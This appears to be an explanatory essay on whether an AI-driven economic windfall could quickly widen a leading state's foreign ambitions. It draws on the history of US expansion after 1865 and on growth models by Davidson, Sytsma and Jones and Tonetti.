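# Would an AI windfall shorten the lag between a state's power and its ambitions?

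## What is the lag between a state's power and its ambitions?

The lag between a state's power and its ambitions is the time between a gain in its relative power and the matching expansion of its foreign aims. A country can grow rich, populous and technically advanced while its government still acts abroad like that of a much smaller one, sometimes for decades. Historians and political scientists know the lag mainly from the great powers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The lag has new importance because artificial intelligence might make one country far richer within a few years and give its government new ways to use the wealth. A state with modest aims today could then adopt larger ones much sooner than past experience suggests.

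### Why power should widen a state's aims

The idea behind the lag comes from realism, a family of theories in international relations. Realists explain what states do mainly by how much power each has compared with the others, in a world with no government above them. In *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, Rose (1998) identified one version of realism in five then-recent books and named it neoclassical realism. By power, neoclassical realists mean resources such as wealth, people and armed forces. They don't mean the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, because that ability could be judged only from a state's successes, and using it to explain those successes would be circular. A state's aims are the goals that guide its conduct abroad.

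The central prediction is that, over the long run, a state will seek more influence abroad as its relative resources grow and scale back its ambitions as they shrink. Resources are measured against those of other states, so if every country doubled its output in the same year, none would have gained on the rest. Robert Gilpin, whom Rose quotes, reasoned about states much as an economist reasons about households, expecting a richer state to choose a larger bundle of goals than a poorer one.

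Rose gives an American example. In 1821 John Quincy Adams advised his country against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy", and in 1917 Woodrow Wilson took it to war to make the world safe for democracy. Throughout that period, Americans believed that other nations should adopt institutions like theirs. To explain the change, Rose would look first at the huge growth in American power between 1821 and 1917, and only then at ideas or presidential psychology.

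Rose wrote, however, that there is "no immediate or perfect transmission belt" between a state's power and its policy. Leaders act on the power they believe they have, and they cannot always use the country's resources as they would like. Pressure from abroad usually narrows the list of sensible policies but leaves more than one. A state's policy may therefore bear little relation to its actual power for years at a time. Rose expected countries with weak governments to adjust more slowly or less directly.

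Rose admitted that the theory has a serious weakness. It predicts that states will expand "eventually" but gives no date, so its defenders can answer any critic who points to a rich but inactive state by asking for more time. They can also explain away such a state by appealing to what its leaders perceived, and Rose foresaw critics calling these appeals a "giant fudge factor". Arguments about AI rest on a comparative form of the prediction, which is easier to test. If two states make the same gain in power, the one whose government can use the gain more readily should widen its aims sooner.

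Not all realists accept that power by itself widens a state's aims. In *From Wealth to Power*, first published in 1998 and one of the five books Rose reviewed, Zakaria (1999) asked what turns rich nations into great powers. The book contrasts classical realists, who think states expand when they have the power to, with defensive realists, who think states expand when they are threatened. On the defensive view, an AI boom that made a country safer would give it less reason to expand.

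The two views are hard to separate in practice, because a strong state tends to find more things threatening. Melvyn Leffler, in a history of the early Cold War that Rose discusses, attributed the Truman administration's worries about the Soviet Union partly to America's increased strength. Officials worried less about an immediate attack than about possible future challenges to the wider American position.

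### From national power to state power

A government does not own the country it governs. National power is all the wealth, people and technology in a country, whoever controls them. State power is the part of it that the government can extract and direct to its own ends. Zakaria drew this distinction to explain why the United States, the richest country in the world by 1885, was still a minor power abroad. One can write the relation as a product:

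state power = national power × the share the government can extract and direct

Suppose a country has 100 units of resources and its government can direct 5 per cent of them. State power is then 5. If resources double and the share stays the same, state power doubles to 10. If the share also triples, to 15 per cent, state power reaches 30, six times its original level. But if resources double while the share halves, state power stays at 5, even though the citizens are richer. Nobody can measure power in such units, and the example leaves out what rivals are doing. But it shows why AI might matter more than an ordinary boom, which mainly increases resources, while AI might also increase the share the government can direct.

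Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, uses the term slightly differently, defining state power as the state's relative ability to extract and mobilise resources from society, which is closer to the share than to the product. The two factors also affect each other. Sabet, reviewing *From Wealth to Power*, objected that the growth of the American economy had created the need for a professional bureaucracy, so that national power partly explains state power. He added that Zakaria's argument that the country did not expand until it had organised itself at home comes close to a tautology. This objection holds if one infers the government's share from how boldly it acted abroad, but it is much weaker if one measures the share beforehand, by tax receipts, numbers of officials and legal powers.

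A friction is anything inside a country that delays the turning of national power into wider foreign aims. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman, in *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*, describe leaders who must respond to events abroad while at home they extract resources, work through existing institutions and keep important supporters on their side. Those leaders may also misread the situation they are responding to. That description contains four frictions:

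- Extraction means getting the money and materials. A treasury that lives on customs duties gains little from a boom in factories at home.
- Administration means having the staff and organisation to use them. A foreign ministry of a few dozen clerks cannot run colonies on three continents, however much money it has.
- Consent means the cooperation of voters, soldiers, taxpayers and legislators. On Thomas Christensen's account, which Rose summarises, Harry Truman used conflict with China's communists to win public support for a costly mobilisation against the Soviet Union.
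- Perception means leaders noticing how strong their country has become. Christensen also found that Truman's officials recognised the true distribution of power only in 1947, when the extent of Britain's decline suddenly became plain to them.

"Friction" is a neutral term here. A parliament that refuses money for a war is a friction, though it may be right to refuse. Removing one friction may not shorten the lag. If a state needs five years to build a diplomatic service and fifteen to win over its voters, and does both at once, automating the diplomats saves no time. Leaders can also misjudge their state's strength in either direction, and those who overrate it may expand before they have the means.

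### What AI might change

An AI windfall is a large, fast gain in wealth and capability that a country gets from leading in advanced AI. The biggest windfall would probably come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions differ. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

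The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, was 2116. Much of a windfall depends on adoption, because a capability adds nothing to a country's output until people use it, though an army might find uses for it early. Both dates may be far too late. When Sarma and colleagues wrote, in early 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years.

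An aggressive state that uses new strength aggressively surprises nobody. The harder case is a benign leading state, one far ahead of the others in power whose present aims are limited and well meant. Would a state that wants little today still want little once it could have a great deal more? The claim that AI would quickly widen such a state's aims, and that the state could do little beforehand to prevent it, is really a chain of six smaller claims:

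1. A windfall comes. In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, government economists accept Robin Hanson's point that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth.
2. One state keeps it. If rivals copy the technology quickly, relative power barely moves. The tentative conclusion of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so), but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading.
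3. The government can use it. The new wealth has to reach the treasury, and officials or machines have to turn it into ships, aid, intelligence and whatever else foreign policy requires.
4. The public cannot stop it. A government with income and staff from AI might need its citizens less, or might simply move too fast for them. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson of Forethought warned that AI could compress decades of technical development into a few years and leave democratic institutions unable to adapt.
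5. Leaders want more. They have to notice the new power, and they have to prefer using it abroad to spending it at home.
6. Promises do not hold. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a state's intentions can change after it makes a promise, because new people take office and because those already there change their minds. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks heavy now may also look trivial to a much richer state.

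The thesis needs most of these six claims, though not all at full strength. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all six being true would be about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 53 per cent. Some failures would also damage the thesis more than others. If the technology spreads at once, no state gains on the rest and there is no lag to shorten. If voters keep an effective veto, a state's aims widen only as far as voters allow. If promises hold, a state could grow much stronger without widening its aims, which is presumably what a benign leading state would want. Each claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for one is a poor guide to the next. Growth models don't show whether citizens would keep control of their government, and experiments on public support for war don't show whether the growth will come.

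## What held American ambitions back after 1865, and what released them?

The best-known evidence for a lag comes from the United States in the decades after the Civil War ended in 1865. The American economy grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1873 and 1913, compared with 1.6 per cent for Britain's, and by 1885 the United States had the largest share of the world's manufacturing. But its standing abroad hardly changed. Between 1865 and 1890 it acquired only Alaska, the tiny Midway Islands and basing rights in Samoa, while Britain and France each took more than three million square miles of new colonies. Around 1890 its army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and its navy was weaker than Italy's. These figures come from Zakaria's book, and David Gordon repeated them in *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (The Mises Review, 1998), where he accepted the book's facts but attacked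 its method.

The American diplomatic service was similarly small. Brown (2004), in *Time of transition*, counted 25 ministers resident in foreign capitals and no ambassadors. They were paid so poorly that Secretary of State William Evarts threatened to carve "Come ye disconsulate" above his door.

European statesmen of the eighteenth century used the term "Dutch disease" for the failure of the Netherlands, a rich trading state, to expand as they expected. (Economists now use the term for the harm that resource exports can do to a country's other industries.) Zakaria thought the United States had failed to expand in the same way, and he wanted to know why that changed.

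### Fifty-four opportunities

Historians had usually asked why the United States expanded in the years before the First World War. Zakaria compared it with the European powers and asked why it had not expanded sooner and further. *From Wealth to Power* examines 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 when the country could have widened its influence abroad, in places as different as Canada and the Dominican Republic. It compares what the government did each time with what two theories predicted.

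Defensive realism predicts that the United States would have expanded abroad when it was in danger. Zakaria's theory, state-centred realism, predicts that it would have done so when its leaders saw state power increase, not just national power.

According to a review of *From Wealth to Power* published by the Foundation for Economic Education, the United States took 6 of 22 opportunities to expand between 1865 and 1889 (27 per cent), and 25 of 32 between 1889 and 1908 (78 per cent). The most important of the first six were the purchase of Alaska in 1867 and the start of an ocean-going navy in the 1880s, so expansion in Zakaria's sense included more than annexing land. Amr Sabet's review of the book reports that Zakaria judged 15 of the 22 earlier cases to fit state-centred realism and 2 to fit defensive realism, with 5 too unclear to assign. Zakaria also found, in a passage that Rose quotes,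 that the United States usually pulled back when it faced a real threat and became more active as it grew safer.

The 54 decisions were not independent of one another. The war of 1898 alone led to the annexations of Hawaii, Guam, Puerto Rico and the Philippines, and each success made the next one easier to argue for. The individual cases are therefore more informative than the jump from 27 to 78 per cent, even though a jump that large would hardly ever happen by chance among independent decisions.

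### The refusals

Presidents and their ministers were ambitious in these years. William Seward, secretary of state under Lincoln and Andrew Johnson, told a Boston audience in 1867 that if he lived another thirty to fifty years, he would give them the American continent and "the control of the world". An essay in The New York Review of Books lists his overtures for British Columbia, French Guiana, Cuba, Haiti, Puerto Rico and other territories. All failed, largely because Congress would not approve them.

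Ulysses Grant, president from 1869, wanted to annex the Dominican Republic, and his government negotiated a treaty to do so. The Senate split 28 to 28 on the treaty in 1870, leaving it ten votes short of the required two-thirds of senators voting, as Not Even Past's *An Overlooked Success* reports. Zakaria traced the Senate's refusal to the structure of the government, in which the president had few officials of his own and the Senate was trying to take control of foreign policy.

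But the senators had their own reasons, which *The Constitutional Lion in the Path* (Erman, 2018) traces to what they thought annexation would entail. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 had made everyone born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, and an older tradition held that all American territory would eventually become states. Officials of both parties therefore assumed that annexing a country meant giving its people citizenship at once and seats in Congress later. Grant liked that prospect because he imagined a state in which 150,000 citizens of colour would strengthen Reconstruction, the federal effort to secure the rights of former slaves. The same prospect led many senators to refuse. Carl Schurz, a Republican from Missouri, foresaw ten or twelve tropical states whose representatives could tip the balance of national politics.

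Seward's treaty for the Danish West Indies failed in the same way, although the islanders had already agreed to join. Either a weak executive or racism working through a constitution that guaranteed rights could explain both refusals, and the vote itself is consistent with each explanation. The difference matters because a larger civil service would have prepared Grant's treaties better but would not have won him the votes of ten more senators.

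The two refusals to annex Hawaii are the most instructive because they came late, in the period that Zakaria counted as expansionist, when the executive had already become much stronger. In 1893 a group of American businessmen and planters overthrew the Hawaiian government and asked the United States to annex the islands. Opponents in Congress again objected to making the inhabitants citizens. Supporters suggested attaching the islands to California as a county, so that such a small population would not get two senators, but this didn't persuade enough of their colleagues. A second attempt in 1897 also failed.

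### How the government grew stronger

The federal government changed a good deal between the late 1870s and the late 1890s, mostly for domestic reasons. Zakaria writes, in a passage Rose quotes, that the modern American state emerged chiefly to cope with the pressures of industrialisation. Before then, a tiny central bureaucracy could not get men or money from the state governments or society at large.

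Zakaria followed the change along four lines. In rough terms, they are scope (how much a government takes on), autonomy (how free its officials are from outside interests), coherence (how well its parts act together) and capacity (how much it can carry out). Reformers weakened the patronage system, under which parties gave government jobs to their supporters, and began to replace it with a professional civil service. Federal revenue rose, and the government started to regulate business and enlarged its foreign service and armed forces. Zakaria described the earlier changes as patchwork, with systematic efforts coming only later.

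The navy shows how administration, money and consent worked together. After the Civil War, naval spending had fallen to about $20 million a year, and Congress saw no point in competing with European fleets. When public finances improved in the early 1880s, Congress became more willing to spend, and William Chandler, secretary of the navy under President Chester Arthur, began to rebuild the fleet. By 1898, according to the essay in The New York Review of Books, the American navy ranked third in the world. Without those ships, no president could have attacked Spain in the Pacific.

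Power also shifted from Congress to the president. Zakaria argues that by the mid-1890s the executive could bypass Congress or press it into supporting expansion. The clearest example is from 1900, when William McKinley sent troops to China without consulting Congress, to help put down the Boxer uprising. According to Zakaria, no earlier president had used force against a recognised government without a declaration of war. But McKinley did this after defeating Spain, so it is better evidence that the war strengthened the presidency than that a stronger presidency helped bring on the war.

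Even after all this reform, the American government was still far behind its European counterparts, as Alan Ryan noted in *A theory of growing concerns* (1998), his review of the book for Times Higher Education. If Zakaria is right, a country with enormous resources needed only a modest improvement in its machinery of government, and a president in charge of foreign policy, to act like a great power. It may also be that the machinery was never the main obstacle.

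### The war of 1898

The war with Spain began over Cuba, which Congress promised from the start not to annex. The war lasted less than four months, and by early July, while it was still being fought, Congress had finally annexed Hawaii. Supporters of annexation still had no convincing answer to the constitutional objections. They argued that the navy needed the islands, and one asked whether "fine, silken, glossy arguments about the Constitution" should be allowed to put troops in danger. Congress acted by resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house, so supporters no longer needed two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty. Richard Maass, a political scientist speaking at a forum published by the Cato Institute (2020), said politicians also thought Hawaii's population was small enough, and its government sufficiently in the hands of American businessmen, for the islands to be Americanised.

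Largely the same legislators who refused to annex Hawaii in 1897 agreed to it in 1898, and the civil service had hardly changed. An emergency released this particular ambition by making refusal look like a failure to support the troops.

The annexation of the Philippines came about differently. In March 1898 the British ambassador asked McKinley to publicly support open trade with China. McKinley agreed with the policy but declined to say so because he wanted to stay out of European complications. *The Psychology of Stickiness* (Mukharji, 2022) traces how this cautious president came to annex a country of 9 million people some 7,000 miles from California.

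Planners at the Naval War College had suggested attacking Spain's Pacific fleet, and Commodore George Dewey destroyed it in Manila Bay within hours. McKinley then sent 11,000 more troops to take the city. By mid-September he wanted some territory, perhaps the main island of Luzon, but had not decided how much. Of his five peace commissioners, three favoured taking all the islands, one wanted only a portion and one wanted none. On 28 October McKinley told them to demand all of the Philippines. Spain ceded them for $20 million, and in February 1899 the Senate approved the treaty with one vote to spare.

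Some historians explain the decision as a series of strategic steps. McKinley wanted a coaling station, which seemed to require holding Manila, and holding Manila seemed to require holding Luzon. Taking Luzon alone seemed likely to start a scramble among the other powers for the rest of the islands. Mukharji accepts much of this but asks why McKinley cared about the islands at all, since he had shown no interest in them before the war. Mukharji's answer is the endowment effect, the tendency of people to value a thing more once they regard it as theirs. In private as well as in public, McKinley spoke of "leaving" the islands and of taking down the flag, as though the United States already owned them. Mukharji argues that if Spain had abandoned the Philippines before the war, McKinley would almost certainly not have sent an army to replace it.

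Mukharji's later article, *The Meddler's Trap* (2023), describes the beliefs that kept McKinley in the Philippines. He doubted that Filipinos could govern themselves, expected chaos and a war among the great powers if the Americans left, and thought that American rule could prevent both. Seward had large aims but no means of carrying them out, whereas McKinley had the means first, used them for a limited purpose, and then found that his aims had grown. McKinley's case is the more worrying precedent for a state that begins with modest intentions.

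Zakaria also argued that the war changed how American leaders saw their country's power. He found that their view of it shifted suddenly, and more in response to wars and crises than to statistics. On his account, the easy defeat of Spain made the country's growing power plain to them, which led to the dramatic expansion of the following years. The dates only partly support him. In 1895, three years before the war, the American government had already called itself "practically sovereign" in the Americas and demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration. Britain agreed. American leaders evidently already felt strong in their own hemisphere, so the war probably did more to extend that confidence to Asia than to create it. If Mukharji is right about McKinley, a new sense of possession contributed as much to the expansion as a new sense of strength.

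### Objections to Zakaria's explanation

Erman's history offers a rival account of the whole period. Before the Fourteenth Amendment, the United States had annexed territory at least once every fifteen years. After buying Alaska in 1867, it went more than thirty years without an annexation, and Erman attributes the pause in large part to the obligations that the Constitution attached to new land. He took his title from the naval strategist Alfred Mahan, who complained in 1897 that every project of annexation met a "constitutional lion in the path". On this view, lawyers and judges removed the obstacle, much of it after the annexations had taken place. The Senate declared that its approval of the 1899 treaty was not meant to make Filipinos citizens, and between 1901 and 1925 the Supreme Court developed a doctrine that let the country hold territories without promising them statehood or full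 constitutional rights.

The United States of the 1880s was also less passive than its refused annexations make it look. Erman points out that the government kept expanding its influence in ways that left foreign sovereignty formally intact. It won preferential access to Hawaii's ports and trade, shared control of Samoa with Britain and Germany, and gained considerable influence over Dominican finances after an American syndicate bought up that country's debt. Meanwhile, the army was conquering Native nations within American borders.

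Maass (2020), in *The Picky Eagle*, examined 23 opportunities for annexation between 1775 and 1898 and reached a conclusion that largely conflicts with Zakaria's. He found that American leaders had always been selective. They wanted thinly populated land such as Louisiana and California, and turned down populous places such as southern Mexico because they did not want the inhabitants as fellow citizens. Annexation stopped when they ran out of territory they wanted, so by this measure American ambition shrank as American power grew. The two scholars disagree partly because Maass studied only annexation, whereas Zakaria counted many kinds of influence. A country can lose interest in annexing land while it acquires fleets, bases and protectorates. But they also selected their cases differently and identified different causes.

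A third explanation treats ideas as the main cause. The reviewer for the Foundation for Economic Education argued that a government's use of force abroad depends on the ideology of those who control it, and American ideology was changing. In the 1880s, writers such as the minister Josiah Strong were telling large audiences that the Anglo-Saxon race would spread across the earth. Brown found that within twenty years newspaper editorialists went from having almost no opinions on foreign affairs to recommending a more active diplomacy. He concluded that expansionist thinking had grown steadily since Seward's time rather than appearing suddenly in the 1890s. This supports Zakaria's argument where presidents are concerned, since Seward and Grant were as expansionist as anyone who came later and still got very little. It supports his argument less where senators and voters are concerned, because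 their change of mind may be what the later presidents needed.

Economic explanations are not much better. Zakaria observed that historians had blamed hard times for both the caution of the 1870s and the expansion of the 1890s, and he doubted that a cause with opposite effects could be central. Sabet replied that the same cause can have different effects in different circumstances, and that Zakaria had admitted that a depression reduced interest in Cuba.

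James Polk is a difficult case for the theory. In the 1840s he presided over vast territorial gains with a central government far weaker than the one Grover Cleveland had when he took office in 1885. One can answer that Polk wanted neighboring land, much of it thinly populated, and that taking it required no ocean-going fleet or colonial service. A government strong enough to take California could therefore still be too weak to take Manila. But this answer makes the strength a state needs depend on its aims, so nobody can call a state weak or strong without first knowing what it wants.

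Ryan, like Sabet, thought the theory close to a tautology. The order of events partly defends it against that charge, since civil service reform and the rebuilding of the navy were under way by the mid-1880s, before most of the expansion they are meant to explain. The Civil War is harder to reconcile with the theory because, as both reviewers note, the supposedly weak American state raised enormous armies between 1861 and 1865. It could extract resources when enough people thought the cause justified it, which suggests that a lack of willingness held the country back after 1865 at least as much as a lack of administrative capacity.

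Ryan also brought up the 1930s, when American foreign policy was passive even though the federal government was much larger than it had been under McKinley. Zakaria conceded in passing that his theory was little use for that decade. The theory can still hold if a capable state is necessary for expansion but not sufficient. It would then predict that a stronger government will be able to expand if it wants to, but not that it will want to.

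Gordon went too far in calling Zakaria's table of the 22 early cases worthless on the grounds that decisions to expand and decisions not to expand could both count in favour of the theory. A theory may predict refusals from a weak government and acceptances from a strong one, and Zakaria did not count all 22 cases in his theory's favour. A better reason for caution is that, if the government counts as weak before 1889 and strong afterwards, the 54 cases amount to a single comparison between two eras. Anything else that changed around 1890 then fits the counts equally well. The western frontier was closing, for example, and energies that had gone into settling it were free for other uses.

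Zakaria also chose the opportunities himself and judged what had happened in each. Choosing fairly is hard, because a president who expects the Senate to refuse may never open negotiations, and the opportunity then goes unrecorded. Missing such opportunities would hide some of the friction Zakaria was looking for, so it would not necessarily have helped his theory. A second scholar could score the same cases without knowing the theory, which could show how much the results depended on Zakaria's judgement.

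The order of events is fairly well established, however much weight one gives each cause. Over about two decades, Americans built a more capable administration and their presidents gained power relative to Congress, and the country's aims abroad then widened. But this is a single case, and the country's laws, racial politics and ideas about empire were changing at the same time. It also took a war to get the Senate to approve annexing Hawaii and the Philippines.

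## How large could an AI windfall be, and could one country keep it?

Between 1873 and 1913, the American economy grew fast enough to double in size relative to Britain's every 21 years. Some people think advanced AI could give a leading country the same relative gain in about three years, while most economists expect even rapid AI progress to add only a percentage point or so to annual growth. The leader might not keep any relative gain if other countries soon copied the technology.

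### Growth that feeds on itself

An economy grows partly by turning some of its output into machines, tools and new ideas that help it produce more. It cannot quickly turn output into workers, because children take about twenty years to grow up. AGI and capable robots would remove this limit. A firm could spend its profits on chips and robots that do the work of extra staff, then spend what they earned on more. Tom Davidson, in the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, argues that this loop would make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising.

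Growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their sizes never changes. Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with a hyperbolic curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. If k = 0.01, two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1 at first grow by 2 and 1 per cent a year. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. After 40 years the outputs are 10 and 1.67, and the ratio is 6. At year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only the period before shortages of land, energy or materials slow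 growth.

In this example the larger country pulls away without attacking anyone, which is why Davidson connects growth with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined that term in 2014 as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Davidson thinks a state might gain such a lead through growth alone, without breaking any international norm, though people usually imagine it coming from weapons. But to end up with nearly all the world's output, the state's economy would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson guesses that the stock of factories and robots might double in about a year soon after AGI, and in weeks at the limits of technology.

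### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Davidson considers four objections, starting with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large, and the United States would fall behind. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. That figure works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce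 more than half of world output.

Another objection is that the leader would depend on foreign suppliers. Firms in many countries carry out essential steps in making advanced chips, and if the American government cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson does not think this objection succeeds. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half of what remained, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in less than two years. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

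He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow quickly in the twentieth century. AI seems particularly easy to copy. According to Davidson, OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can also train their own models on its outputs. Rivals can buy robots and take them apart.

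Commerce would spread the technology even if nobody copied it. AGI would make mental work inexpensive, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be outside the leading country. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories. If several American companies competed to provide this service, the German firms might keep most of the profit, and each generation of robots would build the next one in Germany.

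His last objection is that a bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for its own members to split. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and a single country faces less risk because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

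Davidson concludes that the leader would need a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, mainly because copying is so easy. The government would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales and keep out spies and hackers. It might also have to exclude friendly democracies, and Davidson expects many Americans would dislike that. He thinks a coalition might block diffusion to authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips, or that a small group might block diffusion after seizing power.

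A government that sets out to keep the rest of the world from catching up has already expanded its aims, whatever it later does with its lead. The growth argument therefore cannot fully explain how a benign leading state becomes ambitious, because the state would have to become ambitious before it received the largest windfall. Its ambitions might grow gradually, though. Controls that keep chips from a hostile country's army also slow that country's economy, and a government could tighten them year after year for security reasons without ever deciding to dominate anyone.

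Davidson adds that a country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country far ahead in technology might claim much of the rest before others could. He is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources. Claiming the solar system would itself be another expansion of the country's ambitions.

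### A model of leads that widen

Davidson's curve does not include diffusion. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model that includes catch-up by followers and asked when a leader would still pull away. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that widens through economic feedback until rivals cannot catch up. Sytsma treats it as a capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to.

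The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with three main gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in the computing capacity they have to run it. Imitation and catch-up investment tend to close all three. But better AI finds more uses, and wider use generates experience that improves the AI. The extra income also pays for hardware, which lets the leader use still more AI. Leaving aside hardware limits and the leader's initial head start, the core of the model is two equations:

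change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap

A negative λ means that the gap would close if nothing else widened it. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. When both λs are negative, the lead still widens if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. For example, if both λs are −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are each 0.1 (product 0.01) but grows if they are each 0.3 (product 0.09). A positive λₓ represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up its own improvement faster than rivals can copy it. The lead then widens for every combination of the other values that Sytsma considered.

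Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo method, drawing them at random from wide ranges and running the model forward for 20 years. The 4,000 runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and economies in which investment responded quickly or slowly. Depending on these conditions, 20 to 24 per cent of runs produced the kind of lead that fades. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs the lead was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but barely changed how often the lead faded.

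These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. λₓ was equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight had a positive λₓ, which produces an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had such an explosion. The other 82 were about one in twenty of the roughly 1,500 runs that must have had a negative λₓ. The model therefore supports the claim that a small lead can become overwhelming if AI improves itself faster than others can copy it, and that this is possible but rare otherwise.

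Sytsma also tested how a follower could respond, and found that acting early generally worked better than acting forcefully later. If the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, the strongest package of restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the relevant runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 per cent of those with one.

The main version of the model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so a labour shortage never limits production. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, but its timing would probably change. The model also leaves out alliances, trade in goods between the blocs and any loss of control over the AI.

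*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on whether AI is close to driving its own progress. It estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional researchers or computing power if each one-point rise in an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A rough calculation, based on reports of how much AI was helping engineers, put the gain at about 9 per cent. That figure had been rising, and the paper does not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. It also warns that AI might become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other valuable work. If so, a laboratory could pull ahead of its rivals long before its country pulled ahead of other countries.

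### Why most economists expect less

Economists who expect slower growth often point to bottlenecks. A hospital with free and instant diagnosis still has only so many nurses and beds. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such bottlenecks weak links, and they calculate how much output would rise if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

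Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy, and σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so with σ = 0.5 even infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, automating all of it would raise output by less than 20 per cent. But the gain is very sensitive to σ. It rises to 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples.

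They also simulated growth over time, allowing automation to speed up research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects large gains only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

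This view has some historical support. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2 per cent (Jones, cited in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). But people still had to do all the work that those computers could not. AGI with good robots would, by definition, leave much less for people to do, so the comparison is weakest in the case that matters here.

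Those who expect faster growth mostly think the weak links will be automated sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, predicted growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because automation would come earlier than Jones allowed. According to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and several economists have also built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both camps expect explosive growth if machines take over every essential task, but they disagree about whether and when that will happen.

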